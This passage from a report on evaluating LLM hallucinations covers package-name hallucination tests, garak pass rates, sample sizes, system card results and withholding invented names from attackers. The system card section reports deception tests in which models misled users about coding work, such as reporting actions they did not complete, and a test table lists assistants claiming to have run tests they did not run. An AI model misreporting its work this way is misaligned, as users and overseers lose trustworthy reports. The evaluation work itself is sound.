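The method also changed more than package names. Spracklen and colleagues used KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing has changed, to measure how far the model's word probabilities had moved from their original values. For the smaller model it was 0.08 for code, 1.42 for package recommendations and 0.99 for general instructions. They emphasise the large difference between code and package recommendations, but responses to general instructions had changed about 70% as much as package recommendations. KL divergence also doesn't measure whether the new responses were more or less accurate.

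### What a narrow improvement implies

The restriction to real package names is the clearest evidence against using the package hallucination rate as a proxy for general factuality. On HFuzzer, a copy of DeepSeek-Coder with the restriction has a rate of 0%, and a copy without it has a rate of 8.39%. The two copies have identical parameters, so they are equally likely to get Einstein's date of birth wrong.

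The other methods give weaker evidence because they change the model itself, and nobody measured the effect on its general factuality. Unlearning, for example, might have raised or lowered the model's factual accuracy overall. Gains in recall and faithfulness alongside a lower package hallucination rate would support the idea of a shared mechanism. The existing studies show that the package hallucination rate can fall while coding ability halves, stays the same or improves slightly, so a lower rate is weak evidence about even the most closely related skill.

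These results don't rule out a correlation among models whose developers have never tried to reduce package hallucinations. In such models, a low rate may well result from better training data or greater general ability, which would also help with other facts. But an outsider usually can't tell whether a commercial coding tool checks names against a registry or whether its developer trained the model on lists of real packages. Both are easier than making a model more reliable in general, and developers have good security reasons to do them. As these measures become more common, a low package hallucination rate will be weaker evidence of accuracy on other facts.

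## Choosing and reporting a set of tests

Lamba and colleagues point out that most hallucination benchmarks cover a single task, such as answering questions or summarising. A tester therefore usually needs several benchmarks, chosen according to what people will use the model for and which errors would harm them.

### A coding assistant that installs packages

Suppose a company wants an assistant that writes code, runs install commands and fixes whatever fails. The most dangerous error is an install command for an invented package, because an attacker may own the name by the time the command runs. Other errors need their own tests:

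| Error | Test |
|---|---|
| Invents a package for an ordinary job | Package-name test with natural prompts |
| Accepts a false package name from a user | Package-name test with induced prompts |
| Installs a real package that is wrong for the job | A programmer reads a sample of the install commands |
| Calls a function that the package lacks | Run the code, or use a benchmark such as *Delulu* |
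| Claims to have run tests that it didn't run | Compare its final report with the log of its commands |

The tester should leave the assistant's search and install tools switched on, since a registry lookup can change the result. Everything should run on an isolated computer. The tester should collect package names from the command log as well as the finished code. If the assistant tries to install an invented package, gets an error and switches to a real one, the invented name won't appear in the finished code. But if an attacker had registered that name, the first command would have installed malware.

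Krishna and colleagues suggest that coding tools include a check that flags any package missing from the registry when the model's training data ended. An assistant with such a check is worth testing with the check on, to show what users will experience, and with it off, to show how much they depend on the check.

These tests don't cover names that attackers register later, or malware in the dependencies of a real package. They also can't show how the assistant would handle the company's private packages unless the tester adds those to the prompts and the list of valid names.

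### A legal research tool

A legal research tool searches a database of court decisions and writes an answer with citations. A program can look up every citation, but this check detects only invented cases. In the study by Magesh and colleagues, tools that retrieved real documents still hallucinated on 17–33% of the questions, often by misdescribing a real case or relying on an overruled one.

Lawyers therefore have to read a sample of the answers and check whether each cited case supports the sentence that cites it and is still good law in the relevant court. The questions should include some with false premises, some on recent changes in the law, and some whose answers differ by state. Incomplete answers should be counted separately.

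Experts take a long time to check answers, so samples are small. If a tool hallucinates on 17% of 200 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 23%. An evaluator would need about 400 questions per tool to reliably distinguish it from a tool with a rate of 25%.

A low rate wouldn't show that the tool finds everything relevant, because an answer can be accurate and well supported but leave out the decision that matters most. To test for omissions, a lawyer has to research the question independently and compare the results. The rate also applies only to the version tested, so a buyer should repeat at least part of the test after a major update.

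### A general model before release

A general model needs a wider range of tests because its developer can't predict everything people will ask it. The tests should at least cover short questions answered from memory, long answers, responses based on a supplied document, and questions about things that don't exist. If the model will write code, the developer should add a package-name test, because a model that scores well on general facts may still often invent package names.

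Each score should appear with an abstention rate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 improved by 7 points over Claude Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience but also answered more often when it was uncertain. A user who wants as many correct answers as possible might welcome both changes, but a user who can't check the answers might not.

Even a wide range of tests leaves gaps. Most test questions are in English and have short, settled answers, while real conversations can be long, vague and in any language. Developers can partly fill these gaps by testing models on samples of real use, but then they have to decide what is true without an answer key.

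### What developers' system cards report

Developers publish test results in system cards or model cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks at release. Cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google include several hallucination tests, but none of the tests described below covers package names.

The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports one test. It uses anonymised ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measures how often the new model's response contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures.

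OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The selection may also favour the new model, because some conversations may have been chosen for errors that GPT-5.6 Sol made, and almost any other model would do better on those. Users also flag only the errors they notice, so the test probably underrepresents convincing ones.

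Two other tests in the card concern false statements, but OpenAI classes them as tests of deception. One measures how often a model misleads the user about its coding work, for example by reporting an action it didn't complete. The other gives the model a task that would normally need web search, without access to the search tool, and measures how often the model doesn't mention that the tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was four times GPT-6 Astra's on the first test and ten times on the second. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out its usual instructions against it, so these rates don't describe ordinary use either.

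Anthropic relies more on fixed sets of questions. The honesty chapter of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has sections on human feedback, factual questions, factual honesty in several languages, and false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives these results:

- The model answered 70.2% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified correctly, and 70.8% of those in AA-Omniscience.
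- On questions in 12 languages, it answered 12.1% incorrectly and said it was unsure on 55.2%. The questions came from ECLeKTic, a Google dataset based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language.
- It rejected 80.0% of false premises, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The multilingual result shows why abstentions matter. If all the remaining answers were correct, the model was wrong on about 27% of the questions it attempted, not 12%.

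The AA-Omniscience figure is higher than the record 67.2% that Claude Fable 5.1 later scored on Artificial Analysis' own leaderboard. But Artificial Analysis has published only a tenth of its questions, so Anthropic probably used a smaller set, and the two figures may not be comparable.

The false-premise test is the closest of these to an induced package prompt, since both test whether a model accepts something false from the user. But Claude Mythos Preview's 80% on it doesn't show how often the model would accept an invented package.

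Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, reports SimpleQA Verified and the FACTS suite.

### How the FACTS suite combines four tests

*The FACTS Leaderboard* describes a suite with four parts. In FACTS Parametric, the model must answer questions from memory, while in FACTS Search it can use a search engine. FACTS Multimodal contains questions about images, and FACTS Grounding checks responses against a supplied document. The overall score is the plain average of the four accuracy scores.

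An average makes models easy to rank but can hide a change that matters to a particular user. In December 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, 68.8%, compared with 62.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on FACTS Grounding the newer model scored lower, 69.0% compared with 74.2%. A company that only wants summaries of its own documents might therefore prefer the older model.

Equal weights are also somewhat arbitrary. Gemini 3 Pro would stay ahead until FACTS Grounding made up about two thirds of the total, if the other three parts split the rest equally. A tester who combines several tests into one score should also publish each test's score, so that readers can apply their own weights.

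### What a garak pass rate means

garak, the open-source security scanner, sends a model prompts that ask for code, extracts the package names from each response and compares them with a stored list. A response fails if at least one name is missing from the list, so the pass rate is:

pass rate = responses with no unlisted package ÷ all responses

The pass rate is 100% minus the generation-level rate. For example, Krishna and colleagues used garak to collect 455 Rust responses from GPT-4o. Fifty of them contained a hallucinated package, which corresponds to a pass rate of 89%.

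A pass rate of 89% means that 89% of the responses named no invented packages, not that 89% of the packages exist. A response with ten invented packages counts the same as a response with one, and a refusal passes because it names no packages.

The rate also depends on how garak finds the names. In Krishna and colleagues' study, it checked import lines but not install commands, so an invented name that appeared only after `pip install` would pass. They don't describe matching module names to packages, so correct code such as `import cv2` may fail. For Rust, garak also treated whatever came before a double colon as a possible package, which probably inflated the rates in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*.

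The 13 tasks in garak's prompts range from connecting to Flask, a popular web framework, to creating a table in StrombergDB, a database that apparently doesn't exist. A model that failed every StrombergDB prompt and no others would have a pass rate of 92%. Users should therefore check the results for each prompt as well as the total.

### How many package mentions a test needs

Suppose a tester wants to know whether one model's package hallucination rate is 4% and another's is 5%. The usual standard is a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of mentions needed from each model is:

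n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. With rates of 4% and 5%:

n = 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 6,700

The number of prompts a test needs depends on how many packages the model names per prompt. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged about 0.76 mentions per prompt and GPT-5.4-mini about 0.49, partly because of its refusals. At those rates, Claude Haiku 4.5 would need about 8,900 prompts and GPT-5.4-mini about 13,700.

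Detecting smaller differences takes far more data. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 had rates of 4.77% and 4.80%, and distinguishing them would take about eight million mentions per model. Comparing several models also increases the number of mentions needed, because each extra comparison is another chance of a false positive. Churilov made ten comparisons among five models and used a correction that requires a significance level of 0.5% for the strongest result. At that level, distinguishing a 4% rate from a 5% rate takes about 11,400 mentions per model.

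The formula assumes that mentions are independent, but they rarely are. If a response names an invented package in an install command and again in an import line, the tester may count two hallucinations although the model made one mistake. A common adjustment is to multiply n by:

1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the average number of mentions per response, and r measures how alike the mentions in one response are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same verdict). If m = 3 and r = 0.3, the multiplier is 1.6, so the tester needs about 10,700 mentions instead of 6,700. The tester needs even more if the responses vary greatly in length.

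Hallucinated names also recur across responses. Claude Haiku 4.5's 1,098 hallucinated mentions contained only 605 different names. If several prompts concern the same subject, a few frequently repeated names can greatly affect the rate. For example, a model with 335 hallucinations in 6,700 mentions has a rate of 5%. If 50 of those hallucinations were the same name, from 50 prompts about one library, leaving out those prompts would lower the rate to 4.3%. The choice of one subject would then account for most of the difference that the tester hoped to detect.

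Repeating prompts helps less than adding new ones. Krishna and colleagues collected 455 responses per language by running 91 prompts five times each. If the correlation r between responses to the same prompt were 0.5, those 455 responses would be worth only about 150 independent ones.

One way to calculate the uncertainty is to resample whole prompts instead of single mentions. A program draws prompts at random from the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. If many prompts share a subject, the program should draw whole subjects instead. To compare two models, it should use the same draw for both and record the difference between their rates each time.

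Cost is seldom the main obstacle. Churilov estimates from list prices that running 39,969 prompts cost about $11 on DeepSeek V3.2 and $427 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Writing thousands of varied prompts is probably harder than paying to run them.

### What a report should state

Readers can judge a hallucination rate only if they know how the tester measured it. The table lists the minimum they need to know, with examples from *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*.

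| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | gpt-5.4-mini-2026-03-17, the exact identifier that OpenAI's service returned |
| Settings | Mostly defaults, but minimal reasoning for GPT-5.4-mini; one response per prompt |
| Tool access | No coding agents with access to search |
| Prompt type | Natural: 20,163 questions from Stack Overflow and 19,806 requests written by a language model |
| Dates | Responses from 22–28 April 2026; registry checks on 7–8 November 2026 |
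| Exclusions | Extraction noise, standard-library modules, invalid names and module names of real packages, with a count for each |
| Denominator | Both package mentions and all responses |
| Refusals | From 1.27% to 31.51%, with a definition |
| Intervals | 95% Wilson intervals |

A Wilson interval is a confidence interval for a proportion, and it works well even when the rate is very low. If a model invented no packages in 455 responses, the interval would run from 0% to 0.8%, so the tester couldn't claim that the model never invents packages. For Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of 3.63%, the interval is about 3.4% to 3.8%. This is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every mention as independent.

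The report should include refusals because they can move a model from last place to first, as GPT-5.4-mini's results show. If a test uses a model as a judge, the report should also give the judge's version, its instructions and how often it agreed with people.

### Test prompts in training data

Once a test is public, later models may be trained on its prompts. The prompts from Spracklen and colleagues contain no answer key, but many of the Stack Overflow questions have popular answers that name the right packages. A developer could also train a model on the prompts and reward it for naming real packages. Either kind of training would lower the hallucination rate on this test without necessarily improving the model on other requests.

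Churilov acknowledges the risk of contamination but didn't test any new prompts. A tester could check for it by comparing the hallucination rate on the public prompts with the rate on new prompts of the same kind. A much higher rate on the new ones would suggest that the model had trained on the public set.

The new prompts must be as difficult as the original ones, which is hard to arrange. Questions on recent subjects tend to produce more hallucinations anyway, so a higher rate on this year's Stack Overflow questions would prove little. A better comparison might use older questions that just missed selection. Spracklen and colleagues took the 20 older questions with the most votes on each subject, so a tester could take the next 20.

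Testers can also keep part of the set private, as Artificial Analysis does with AA-Omniscience. This gives only partial protection, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the prompts to its developer. Testers should check whether the developer may store the prompts or use them for training.

### Sharing results without the names

A list of invented package names is useful to other researchers, but attackers could also use it to register the names. The current version of Churilov's paper instead gives counts by category, such as how many of the shared names are one edit away from a real package. Its only examples come from npm scopes, which are prefixes such as `@opentelemetry` that already belong to somebody, so no outsider can register names under them. PyPI has no scopes, so all the examples are JavaScript package names. Churilov gives the raw responses only to verified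 researchers who ask for them.

Names can easily leak in other ways. Krishna and colleagues' paper explains slopsquatting with a code example that names a plausible but nonexistent package for storing passwords. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper included 18 names from his list. He also accidentally published the whole list, and deleting it from the current version of his repository wasn't enough because the old versions still contained it. It is safer to keep the names in a separate repository that never becomes public.

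A tester can publish a hash of the list to prove later which names were on it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Churilov published one for his research plan. The hash should cover the whole list, because if each name had its own hash, an attacker could calculate the hashes of likely names and look for matches.

The tester should also tell the registries before publishing, since the registries can block names. This may take some effort. Churilov found that npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports.

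Withholding the names gives only limited protection. The prompts are public, so an attacker could run them on the same models and collect many of the same names cheaply. Churilov's registration study found no effect from the accidental publication, but it could have detected only a large one.
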